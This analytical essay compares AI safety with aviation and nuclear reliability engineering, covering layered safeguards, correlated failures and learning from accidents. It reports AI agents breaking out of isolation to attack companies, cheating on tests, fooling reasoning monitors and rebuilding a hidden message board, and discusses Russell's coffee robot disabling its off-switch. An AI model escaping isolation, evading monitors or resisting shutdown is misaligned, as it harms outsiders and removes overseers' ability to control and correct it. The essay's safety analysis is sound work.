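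A harmful action gets through only if every one of these layers misses it. If five layers each missed 10% of harmful actions independently, only one harmful action in 100,000 would get past them all. But if every layer missed the same 1% of harmful actions for the same reason, at least 1,000 times as many would get through. Adding layers can also block more legitimate actions. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of them, five together could block almost 5%, which gives a company a reason to loosen the layers.

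| Layer | What it relies on | How it could fail together with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's learned behaviour | Filters and monitors built from similar models may have the same blind spots |
| Input and output filters | Usually another AI model reading text | A disguised request may fool both the filter and the main model |
| Monitoring of reasoning | The model's own account of its actions | The monitor may believe a false account |
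| Monitoring of actions | Logs of commands and network traffic | An agent may tamper with the logs, or the monitoring model may misread them |
| Isolation from the internet | Network settings and secure software | Staff may misconfigure it, or the agent may break through it |
| Human review | People's attention and the information they receive | Reviewers may rely on a summary that the model wrote |

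When Anthropic's models attacked real companies during tests in 2026, most of these layers were missing. The tests ran without the cybersecurity filters used on Anthropic's released models, as is normal for such tests, and nobody had noticed that the isolation had failed. The models' training was therefore the main remaining safeguard.

Anthropic later checked which of its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. The monitor that took Mythos 5's reasoning at face value would have missed one. Because these checks came after the incidents, they are better evidence about those failures than about future ones.

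Aviation has had trouble with backups that fail unnoticed. In 1995, the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control system, which had a main valve slide and a spare. The system rarely used the spare, so the spare could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for a long time. The obvious remedy is to check backups often. For example, before each risky AI test, staff could run a small program that tries to reach the internet from inside the isolated environment, and cancel the test if it connects.

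### Which layers are plausibly independent

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is a poor backup for the model's training, because both can fail for the same reason. If the model wrongly concludes that a real company is fictional, the monitor reads the same argument and may accept it. A monitor that sees only the commands and network traffic is a better choice, because it must judge them without that argument. Aircraft similarly measure altitude by both pressure and radar. The two monitors could still share blind spots if they came from the same family of models.

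Isolation is the best candidate for an independent layer. A blocked connection stays blocked even when the model is wrong, and clever wording can't open it. But a failing engine damages hydraulic lines only by chance, while a capable agent may look for a way out of its isolation, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Isolation is therefore fairly independent of a model's confusion, but much less independent of its persistence in finishing a task by any means.

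Human review is also plausibly independent, provided the reviewers see the raw record. In the British institute's incident, the human maintainer who refused the malicious code was outside the test and had their own reasons for suspicion. But Downer cites political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that when several people share responsibility for a task, each may assume that the others will catch any problem. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that four automated layers have already approved an action may check it less carefully.

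Developers can measure how far two layers depend on each other. Bishop uses a dependency factor, which is the rate at which both elements fail divided by the rate that independence predicts:

D = P(both fail) ÷ (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

If D is 1, the failures are independent, and a higher value means they tend to coincide. To calculate D, a developer could simulate 1,000 harmful actions, run each through a filter and a monitor separately, and record every miss. Suppose the filter misses 50 and the monitor misses 40. If their failures were independent, an average of 2 actions would get past both. If 20 do, D is 10 (20 divided by 2), and the pair lets through 2% of harmful actions instead of 0.2%.

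Running the layers separately is important because, in normal use, the filter would block most of the actions before they reached the monitor, and the developer would never learn how the monitor handles those. Developers could also break one layer on purpose, for example by misconfiguring the isolation, and check whether the others still work. Bishop describes something similar in a follow-up to the reactor experiment, where researchers switched individual faults on and off to measure which ones caused joint failures. Some pairs of faults coincided far more often than expected by chance, and others far less often.

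Independence becomes harder to confirm as the layers become more reliable. If the two layers in the example never missed the same action in 1,000 attempts, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the rate of joint misses was below about 0.3%. Independence predicts 0.2%, so 1,000 attempts would be too few to confirm it. For two layers that each miss one action in 10,000, confirming independence would take hundreds of millions of attempts.

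The result also depends on which actions the developer chooses. An attacker will search for actions that get past every layer, so a D measured on ordinary attempts may be too low for deliberate misuse. Some attempts should therefore come from people or models that know how all the layers work and are trying to get past all of them at once.

Like an audit, a measurement of D can go out of date when a model changes, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating it. This matters most when a company upgrades its main model and its monitor together, because two new models from the same family may share blind spots that the old pair did not.

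## Why aviation's record depends on stable designs and long service

Engineers cannot run an aircraft system for billions of hours before it enters service, or be sure that its backup parts will fail independently. Yet airliners are about as reliable as their designers predict. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He argues that tests and calculations alone should not have been enough to achieve ultra-high reliability, meaning at most about one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

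Western-built jet airliners made 998 million flights from 1959 to 2025 and had 520 fatal hull losses, or about one in every two million flights, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. In the 2005 edition, the aircraft was the primary cause of only 17% of the hull losses from 1995 to 2004 for which investigators had established a cause.

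### Judging a new aircraft by the old one

Officially, the FAA calculates a new airliner's reliability from tests of its parts. Downer argues that in practice it looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, and assumes the new aircraft will do about as well. An army judges a rifle similarly, by how often it has failed in the field.

The FAA would struggle to judge a large jet's safety without relying on stable designs and long service. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, quote a 1998 estimate that a manufacturer may spend several hundred times as many hours designing a large jet as the FAA has available to check it.

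Aviation's safety record depends on an enormous amount of flying. Jets flew 78 million hours in 2025, so very rare combinations of weather, wear and human error are likely to turn up somewhere. The industry also has to investigate its failures and correct the design, which the historian Edward Constant calls "recursive practice". Boeing collects what it learns in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when they plan a new jet.

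Finally, aircraft have to change slowly enough for old lessons to remain useful. Downer calls this design stability. Many lessons are very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, and would be worthless for a different kind of structure. Most airliners still have the basic form of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Manufacturers also left fly-by-wire controls and composite materials (such as carbon fibre set in resin) to the military for decades, although both promised to save fuel.

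Downer distinguishes predicting reliability from improving it. An industry that kept building the same aircraft and never investigated a crash could still predict its accident rate quite accurately, but would have no way to lower it.

The Boeing 737 has been in service since the 1960s, and its record shows both the benefits of this approach and a danger.

| Generation of 737 | Fatal hull losses to 2025 | Per million flights |
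|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The 737's crash rate fell by about 90% over its first three generations, partly because of better training and air traffic control. The MAX's higher rate is based on only two crashes in roughly 7 million flights, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 1 per million. But investigators traced both crashes to MCAS, a function that earlier 737 airliners did not have. This modest change was enough to make the older aircraft's record a misleading guide to the MAX's safety.

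Service data support the regulators' calculations a little less strongly than Downer says. The 737-600 to -900 have made about 140 million flights, or perhaps 280 million hours. If one of their systems had never failed catastrophically in that time, analysts could conclude from the 3/λ rule only that it fails less than once in about 90 million hours. To get close to a billion hours, they have to combine the records of many aircraft types, which makes sense only if the types are very similar.

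### Concorde's single crash

Downer uses Concorde as an example of what happens when designers abandon the standard airliner design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's jets. That speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. It entered service in 1976 and had one fatal accident, when Air France flight 4590 crashed after take-off from Paris in July 2000.

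Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights, which gives a rate of 20 fatal crashes per million flights. That count is probably too low. The 2002 edition of Boeing's summary gives a rate of 12.02, which implies about 83,000 flights, and AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives 80,000. Either way, Concorde's rate is at least 150 times that of the 737-600 to -900.

One crash is very little evidence, though. If crashes happen at random, a single crash in 50,000 flights gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 111 crashes per million flights. At the low end, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would be only 2.5%, and at the high end, the chance of one or none would be 2.5%. With 83,000 flights, the interval is about 0.3 to 67.

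Even the lowest of these figures is worse than the 0.08 for the later 737s. But most later 737s flew after Concorde's best years. The 737-100 and -200 are closer to Concorde in age, and their rate of 0.87 is within the interval. An aircraft as safe as those early 737s would have had about a 7% chance of at least one fatal crash in 83,000 flights, so Concorde may have been unlucky.

Downer also compares Concorde with the 737, which he says made about 232 million flights over the same period. That appears to be about double the true number. All the jets in Boeing's 2005 summary had together made only 444 million flights by the end of 2004, and the summary's accident rates imply 105 to 120 million for the 737. AirDisaster gives 76 million. This hardly affects his point, since even the lowest count is about 900 times Concorde's.

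The details of the Concorde crash support Downer's argument better than the statistics do. Concorde's engines shared housings, which regulations forbid on other airliners, and he reports that this contributed to the accident. Authorities withdrew Concorde's airworthiness certificate and grounded the fleet for more than a year while engineers modified it.

The early wide-body jets, such as the Boeing 747 and the DC-10, provide a larger sample. From 1992 to 2001 they had 5.3 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while an older generation of narrower jets had 2.8. This fits Downer's theory, because the wide-bodies differed more from earlier designs. But they also flew longer routes, which left more time for something to go wrong on each flight.

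### Why reactors are harder to know

Downer mainly argues against the belief that because engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe nuclear reactors by the same methods. Official assessments of both combine tests with calculations about backup parts, but reactors have hardly any service record to support the result.

The world had about 400 working reactors in 2011. If every one had run for 60 years without a fault, they would have logged about 210 million operating hours. Jets now fly that many hours in less than three years. Reactors also vary far more than airliners. They use several operating principles, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as earthquakes and floods.

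After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the designs of those plants had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, one plant's years without a meltdown are also irrelevant to the safety of the others.

Downer concludes that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are probably less reliable than official figures suggest. He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have historically occurred about once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than regulators had predicted. He wants governments to study the effects of a major accident, plan for one, and reconsider placing several reactors on one site. His *Rational Accidents* (2024) extends the same doubts to other technologies, including deep-sea drilling platforms.

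The contrast is less sharp in places such as France, which built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, so its operators could learn about many reactors from a fault in one. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* treats wide-body jets as aviation's closest parallel to the reactor industry, but it compares how companies develop new products, which has little to do with whether anyone can prove those products safe.

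### Were airliners really so conservative?

The Boeing 787 is the strongest evidence against Downer. According to MIT Technology Review, composites make up half of its structure by weight, compared with 12% in the previous Boeing jet, the 777. Downer considers this a cautious step because the military had used composites for decades. He acknowledges that *Radical innovation in scaling up* (Slayton and Spinardi, 2016) found that many aviation engineers saw it as radical.

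A factory cuts aluminium parts from existing metal, but it makes a composite material and the part at the same time, so a much larger composite part is in effect made of a different material. In June 2009, when a ground test put the Boeing 787's wings under load, layers of carbon fibre began to separate because the fasteners did not transfer the load properly. Boeing's computer models had not predicted this, and decades of experience with composite tail fins and fighter jets had not prepared the company for an entire composite airliner.

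Other experts have agreed with Downer. In 2011, US government auditors cited experts who called the use of composites "not revolutionary", though the auditors acknowledged that airlines had little experience with them in aircraft structures. *The 787 Dreamliner Difference* (Stansell, 2025) reports that Boeing's engineers think the material has since performed as promised, though this is the company's own account. Boeing's accident table shows no fatal hull loss for the 787, but it leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 because the type of accident was still undetermined.

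Fly-by-wire is a clearer case, because two comparable aircraft families have each made well over 100 million flights. Airbus gave the A320 digital fly-by-wire controls in the 1980s, while pilots of the 737-600 to -900 still move the controls through cables. The original A320 family has 0.07 fatal hull losses per million flights, almost the same as the 0.08 for those 737s. So a major innovation did no lasting harm to the safety record. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) credits technology and a positive safety culture with making flying low-risk.

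Downer replies that the engineers' view of composites as radical only shows how conservative engineers are. That makes his theory difficult to test, since he can call any successful innovation small. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that manufacturers do best when they change a few things at a time and try them first where failure is less serious.

Aircraft designs have also stayed the same for reasons other than safety. In the 1980s, General Electric developed an engine with exposed, specially shaped blades. Studies had suggested that this type of engine could cut fuel use by 30% to 50%, and Boeing planned an airliner around it. But airlines worried about noise and maintenance costs, fuel prices fell, and nobody placed a firm order. Developing a new airliner is also expensive, at an estimated $16 billion for the 787, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep improving existing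 models.

Engineering theory is another reason to doubt Downer's claim that a new design has to start almost from nothing. The Comet crashes led to much research on metal fatigue, which designers could apply to aircraft that looked nothing like a Comet. Theory probably lets designers prevent most failures in a new design. Downer's argument is most convincing for the failures that remain, which are too rare and too specific for theory to predict.

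### How long an AI model stays in service

AI systems gain experience far faster than aircraft do. In early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week. If each made one request a week, those systems would handle 3 billion requests in about a month. That many requests without a serious failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of one in a billion. A popular model could plausibly provide a large share of that evidence before its maker replaced it.

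It is hard to know how many of those requests went wrong, since a company may not notice even when an AI agent has broken into it. A billion short conversations also reveal little about an agent that works for 20 hours with internet access.

Models also change too quickly for one model's safety record to be much use in judging the next. Successors appear within months, when a new airliner would still be in its flight-test programme. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September it was comparing its older models with Opus 5. AISI was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It published experiments that included GPT-6 Astra in October, and by early December it had published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

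Behaviour can shift a lot between neighbouring versions. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5.1 did something severe less than half as often as Mythos 5. Labelling a task as a test sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1. Nobody could have predicted either change from the previous version's record.

AI therefore has aviation's volume of use, but its variety is closer to the nuclear industry's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology have also pointed to AI's fast and uncertain development. Hatz thinks a poor analogy can still be useful, because policymakers can learn from it which methods are unlikely to transfer.

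### What stays the same between models

Some parts of AI change more slowly than the models. Most frontier models are versions of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies also train them in broadly similar ways, first by having them predict text and then by rewarding good results.

This stability is weaker than aviation's. Two aircraft built from the same drawings will fly almost identically, but a model's behaviour depends on its trained weights, and small differences in training can change that behaviour. Anthropic omitted some exercises on accepting blocked tasks from Mythos 5's training, which probably made the model's reasoning more biased even though its architecture was the same.

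The software around the model is a better candidate for a long service record. A company can keep the same isolation, permissions and logging through several generations of models and record how often these controls fail. Lessons about them should also last longer, whereas a remedy for biased reasoning has to be checked again in every new model. The network connection that Anthropic and its supplier left open would have exposed outsiders to any model, and closing it protects them from the next one too.

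Even here, an old record could overstate safety. Isolation that contained weaker agents for years may not contain a more capable one, just as a wing's long service at ordinary speeds would not show that it could withstand Concorde's speed.

### Who loses money after a failure

Keeping a design stable is expensive, because the manufacturer has to delay or give up improvements that could win sales. Downer doubts that regulators can fully enforce such restraint, so it depends on managers who see its value. Managers have a commercial reason to value it, since a reputation for crashes can be disastrous for an aircraft maker.

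Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Will Hunt's 2020 study, based partly on industry interviews, found little sign of competition overwhelming safety as aviation adopted AI. Companies were starting with less critical jobs, such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Many airlines fly both makes, and a frightened passenger may avoid flying altogether.

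One of Hunt's preliminary findings was that the military was even slower than airlines to adopt automation. This seems to conflict with Downer's description of military aviation as the place where manufacturers try out risky ideas. Both could be right, since an air force might accept an unusual wing but still distrust an automated pilot.

The 737 MAX also shows that commercial pressure is not always enough to ensure safety. Boeing paid heavy fines and lost business, but only after 346 people had died. The prospect of those losses had not made the company examine MCAS properly.

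AI companies face a different balance of risks from aircraft makers. Spinardi and Slayton contrast airliners with communications technology, where a late product may never attract enough users, so launching with a few faults can be less risky than launching late. For an aircraft maker, launching too early is the greater risk. AI companies seem closer to makers of communications technology, because a customer can often switch to a rival's newer model without buying any equipment.

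AI companies' customers may also be slower to leave after a failure than airline passengers, who fear for their own lives. The break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed outsiders rather than customers. Lawsuits add some pressure, and a business that lets an agent into its own systems has a strong interest in the agent behaving carefully. Customer pressure is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer can refuse to buy them.

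Customers may not prefer the more cautious product. Even Anthropic's employees found Mythos 5 more usable without the exercises on accepting blocked tasks.

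## Whether theory must come before accidents

Aircraft makers learned much of what they know from crashes. Some AI researchers expect to make AI safe in much the same way, while others think AI is too dangerous to learn about from accidents.

People often confuse two claims in this argument. The first is that nobody should run a dangerous system until a theory can predict how it will fail. The second, more modest claim is that people need to understand enough beforehand to survive failures and learn from them. The history of engineering is hard to reconcile with the first claim but gives a lot of support to the second.

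### Exploding boilers

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared software with steam boilers in a 1992 paper, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. But his patent expired in 1800, and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, which steamboat owners widely adopted. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

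Engineers added valves to release excess steam, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson explains that engineers knew a great deal about engines but little about boilers, such as how pressure built up inside them or how corrosion weakened them. Designers also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

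The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying boiler explosions, with the US government's first research grant for technology. Its experiments disproved several popular theories about the causes, and it published guidelines for building safer boilers. Congress passed an effective law for steamboats in 1852, and accidents fell. Scientists did not work out how boilers generate steam until later, so a partial understanding was enough to prevent many explosions once the government enforced rules based on it.

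Enforcement mattered at least as much as science. Engineers in Britain and the United States could read the same research, but in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which had strict standards by then, and 383 in the United States, where the 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factories. The United States also had about twice as many people and may have had more boilers per person, which would explain some of the difference.

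The history of steam power therefore gives little support to waiting for a complete theory or to relying on accidents for lessons. A parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but Parliament did not act on the recommendation. For decades, people mostly blamed accidents on owners and operators, and seldom on the engineers who had designed the machines.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

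Wilbur and Orville Wright also worked without an adequate theory. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings, measuring the lift and drag of each. They used the results to design their 1902 glider and their 1903 powered aircraft. Ludwig Prandtl, a German physicist, did not publish his theory of how a whole wing produces lift until 1918.

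The Wrights replaced theory with measurement, and they arranged their experiments so that mistakes usually did little harm. They tested wings in a wind tunnel, flew some of their gliders as kites before riding them, and practised low over sand. Flying was still dangerous. In 1908 a propeller failed while Orville was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army, and the crash killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

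AI companies do something similar when they try a training method on a small model first. The Wrights could rely on small wings because air flows around them in roughly the way it flows around large ones. A small AI model is a less reliable guide, because a larger one may have abilities that the small one lacks, including the ability to recognise a test.

### What really happened to the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. The official inquiry, published by the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation as *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), found a more complicated explanation than the popular one, which is that the Comet had square windows and metal cracks at sharp corners.

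The Comet flew twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland went further and tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. Both the company and the regulator believed a cabin that survived this test would not later fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

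By 1953 engineers had begun to worry more about fatigue in pressurised cabins. De Havilland took the front section it had already tested and pressurised it about 16,000 more times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked comfortable.

| Comet cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000, including 2,000 in earlier tests |
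| A used Comet that investigators tested in a water tank | About 3,060, including 1,230 in flight |
| The aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| The aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |

De Havilland used the same section for both tests, and the first had unintentionally made it more resistant to fatigue. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that doubling the pressure did this by permanently stretching the metal at the most highly stressed points. No Comet in airline service had been through this. The inquiry thought it at least partly explained the difference. It also noted that the test section ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them.

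The windows did matter, since the stress at their corners was much higher than de Havilland had suspected. But the Elba aircraft first broke at a small roof window covering a radio aerial, not at a passenger window. The break probably began at a bolt hole near the corner. Rounder windows did not eliminate fatigue either. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later model, with rounded windows, that cracked at its rivet holes during tests.

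De Havilland did have some theory to work from. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, and the company's chief structural engineer knew that an overload might lengthen the test section's life. He badly underestimated the size of this effect when he judged that 16,000 cycles left enough room for it, but the inquiry found his judgement reasonable given what people knew.

Engineers did not correct the mistake after the Elba crash alone. They modified every part of the aircraft that they thought might have caused the crash, but they did not suspect fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the Naples crash came 16 days later. Investigators built the water tank and burst a complete cabin in it only after this second crash. In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

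### Mistakes in a mature field

Engineers' well-supported beliefs can be wrong even after decades of research. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive.

Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage by dividing the skin into ten-inch squares edged with metal straps. The straps were supposed to divert a growing crack so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing's engineers drove 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin tore as they had intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.

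They had not realised that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one too long for the straps to stop. Boeing had tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and its metal sheets were poorly bonded. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put more stress on the rivets.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technical belief was false, although people had good reasons to hold it at the time. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several minor faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. Engineers learn little from a normal accident, which is unlikely to happen twice in the same way. They can learn much more from an epistemic accident, because it will probably happen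 again to similar machines until someone corrects the belief. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs.

He probably goes too far in calling the Aloha accident unforeseeable. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking, and the NTSB criticised the airline's maintenance, though the airline disputed this. Better inspections might have found the cracks even if nobody knew how quickly they could join.

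The idea still fits some of the AI incidents of 2026. AISI, for example, had reasonably assumed that safety training would keep its agents away from outsiders.

The Aloha accident also makes it very hard to defend the claim that theory must predict a system's failures before anyone runs it. Airliners had been flying with aluminium skins for half a century by then. If that was too little experience to predict how such a skin would fail, a rule strictly requiring these predictions would have kept every airliner on the ground.

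### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will become safe through gradual refinement. In a 2023 TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*, he said that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners extremely safe. He argued that anybody can imagine ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. He compared fears of a sudden AI takeover to imagining that engineers would put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it.

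TIME added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation's safety record. Another problem with the comparison is that jet engineers had thermodynamics to work from, as LeCun himself mentioned, and could let an engine destroy itself on a test stand without hurting anyone. His example is good evidence that a technology can improve through failure when people already understand a fair amount about it and can contain the failures, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that lacks those advantages.

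LeCun had debated this in public in September 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an essay arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate. Russell replied that no such desire is necessary. He described a robot that has no fear or hatred and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the plan that earns the most reward includes pressing it, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

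LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He thought that anyone able to build such a machine would know better than to give it that objective without safeguards. He also thought that its makers could change the objective if unforeseen problems appeared, much as societies change their laws, and that if the machine went badly wrong, a second AI built only to stop it could do so.

Russell answered with the example of Facebook, which had once selected content to maximise clicks. Competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the same example supported him, because the company noticed the side effects and changed the objective. He pointed out that early jetliners had lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

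Both of them expected mistakes, but they disagreed about whether people would always be able to correct them afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said during the discussion that correcting mistakes becomes harder as systems become more powerful, because each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

LeCun made the stronger argument that nobody yet had a design for a highly intelligent autonomous machine, so a theory of its safety had nothing definite to describe. That was a fair point in 2019, but it is weaker now that companies run agents for hours at a time and can study how they fail.

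The 2026 incidents partly supported both sides. Nobody had designed the agents that broke into Hugging Face to be hostile, and they were mostly trying to do well on a test, which is close to what Russell had warned about. Skilled organisations also left out basic safeguards, which LeCun had thought would be absurdly incompetent. But people eventually noticed, stopped the tests and repaired much of the damage, as LeCun would have predicted.

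### When the first critical failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that this kind of correction will stop working at some point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI much more capable than people could prevent anyone from switching it off or retraining it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those lack this ability, so the first real test of a safety method would come when a failure could no longer be undone. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. They conclude that governments should halt the development of such systems.

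Some arithmetic shows why irreversible failures matter so much. Suppose that developers need to learn 50 lessons, that each lesson costs one accident, and that each accident has a probability *q* of doing damage from which nobody can recover. If the accidents are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is:

(1 − q)^50

If the risk is 1% per accident, developers have about a 61% chance of getting through. At 10%, the chance is about 0.5%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to keep the risk to about 0.1% per accident, or find a way to learn most of the lessons without accidents.

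The risk probably wouldn't stay constant. Suppose instead that the first 45 accidents are completely recoverable and the last five, involving much more capable systems, each have a 10% chance of being irrecoverable. The average risk per accident is still 1%, and the chance of getting through all 50 is still only about 59%. But after 45 accidents the record would look perfect, which is why the limited harm from AI incidents so far is weak evidence that later ones will be recoverable.

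These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many lessons there are or what *q* is. The chance that a single air crash would end aviation is practically zero, which allowed the industry to keep learning.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden threshold. They argue that a capable system does not gain power as soon as it is invented. Businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they can limit what an AI is allowed to do. A system that misunderstood its instructions would usually fail at something minor before anyone trusted it with something important. They treat the possibility that an AI deceives its testers as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and after release.

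Some of what happened in 2026 fits this view. The agents revealed serious faults before doing anything catastrophic, and developers responded. But slow adoption offers less protection against models that a company tests or uses internally, because those can reach outside systems before any customer has decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on an AI behaving in minor tasks much as it would in important ones, which evaluation awareness makes less certain.

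Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also has a gap. They give good reasons to think that a very capable AI could defeat attempts to correct it, but they cannot show that such an AI would appear without a series of informative failures first. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see weaker versions of the worst problems while they can still fix them. Seeing these would not help if they had different causes from the worst problems.

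Nobody can tell from the record of weaker systems whether theory must come before accidents, but we can ask what a technology needs to improve through failure and how well AI meets those requirements today.

### Five conditions for learning from accidents

For people to learn safely from an accident, five things have to be true:

1. It is survivable. People and institutions can carry on afterwards and change the design.
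2. Somebody notices it.
3. Investigators can explain it.
4. The lesson applies to the next design.
5. Engineers fix the problem before many more people depend on the technology.

Steamboats met the first two conditions, with terrible loss of life, but owners kept buying boilers that engineers could not explain or repair. The Comet failed the third and fifth conditions after the Elba crash but met all five after the Naples crash. The manufacturer redesigned the aircraft, and the new version entered airline service in 1958.

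Every known AI incident so far has been survivable, though the limited harm in 2026 was partly luck. Developers can help keep incidents survivable by isolating agents and limiting their permissions, but this will get harder as models become better at getting around restrictions.

AI accidents can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only when it went back through old transcripts. A boiler failure is easy to notice, but a successful intrusion may leave no obvious sign. Intrusions would be even harder to detect if a model hid its behaviour.

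Investigators can often replay an incident to show what would have stopped an agent from causing harm. They are much worse at explaining how training produced the behaviour, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

A repair can fail quickly when nobody has explained the fault. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' message board without knowing that it existed, and the agents soon built another. Similarly, the engineers who modified the Comet after the Elba crash did not know what had caused it.

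Stable designs help aircraft makers apply past lessons to new aircraft, but AI has little of that stability. Lessons about the software around a model should stay useful longer than lessons about the model's own behavior.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can update or withdraw it for every customer within hours, whereas an airline has to repair aircraft one by one. The company can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Being able to fix a model quickly also does not slow the growth in its use. BOAC's Comets had flown only about 25,000 hours in total by the time the inquiry into the Naples crash was under way, but hundreds of millions of people were using AI every week before developers discovered the problems of summer 2026.

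AI therefore meets the first condition for now, meets the others only in part, and is weakest at noticing failures. Developers could better meet most of these conditions without new theory, by keeping better records and watching agents as they work, but explaining failures depends on how well people understand the models.

### How much theory exists

For years, researchers have used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier results, to make quite good estimates of how accurately a larger model will predict text. But these formulas do not predict whether the model will ignore an instruction or attack the wrong company.

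Interpretability research can explain some individual answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one Claude model added numbers and how it chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That was progress on short tasks, but an agent's run can contain thousands of actions.

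Other researchers are studying training itself. On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward itself.

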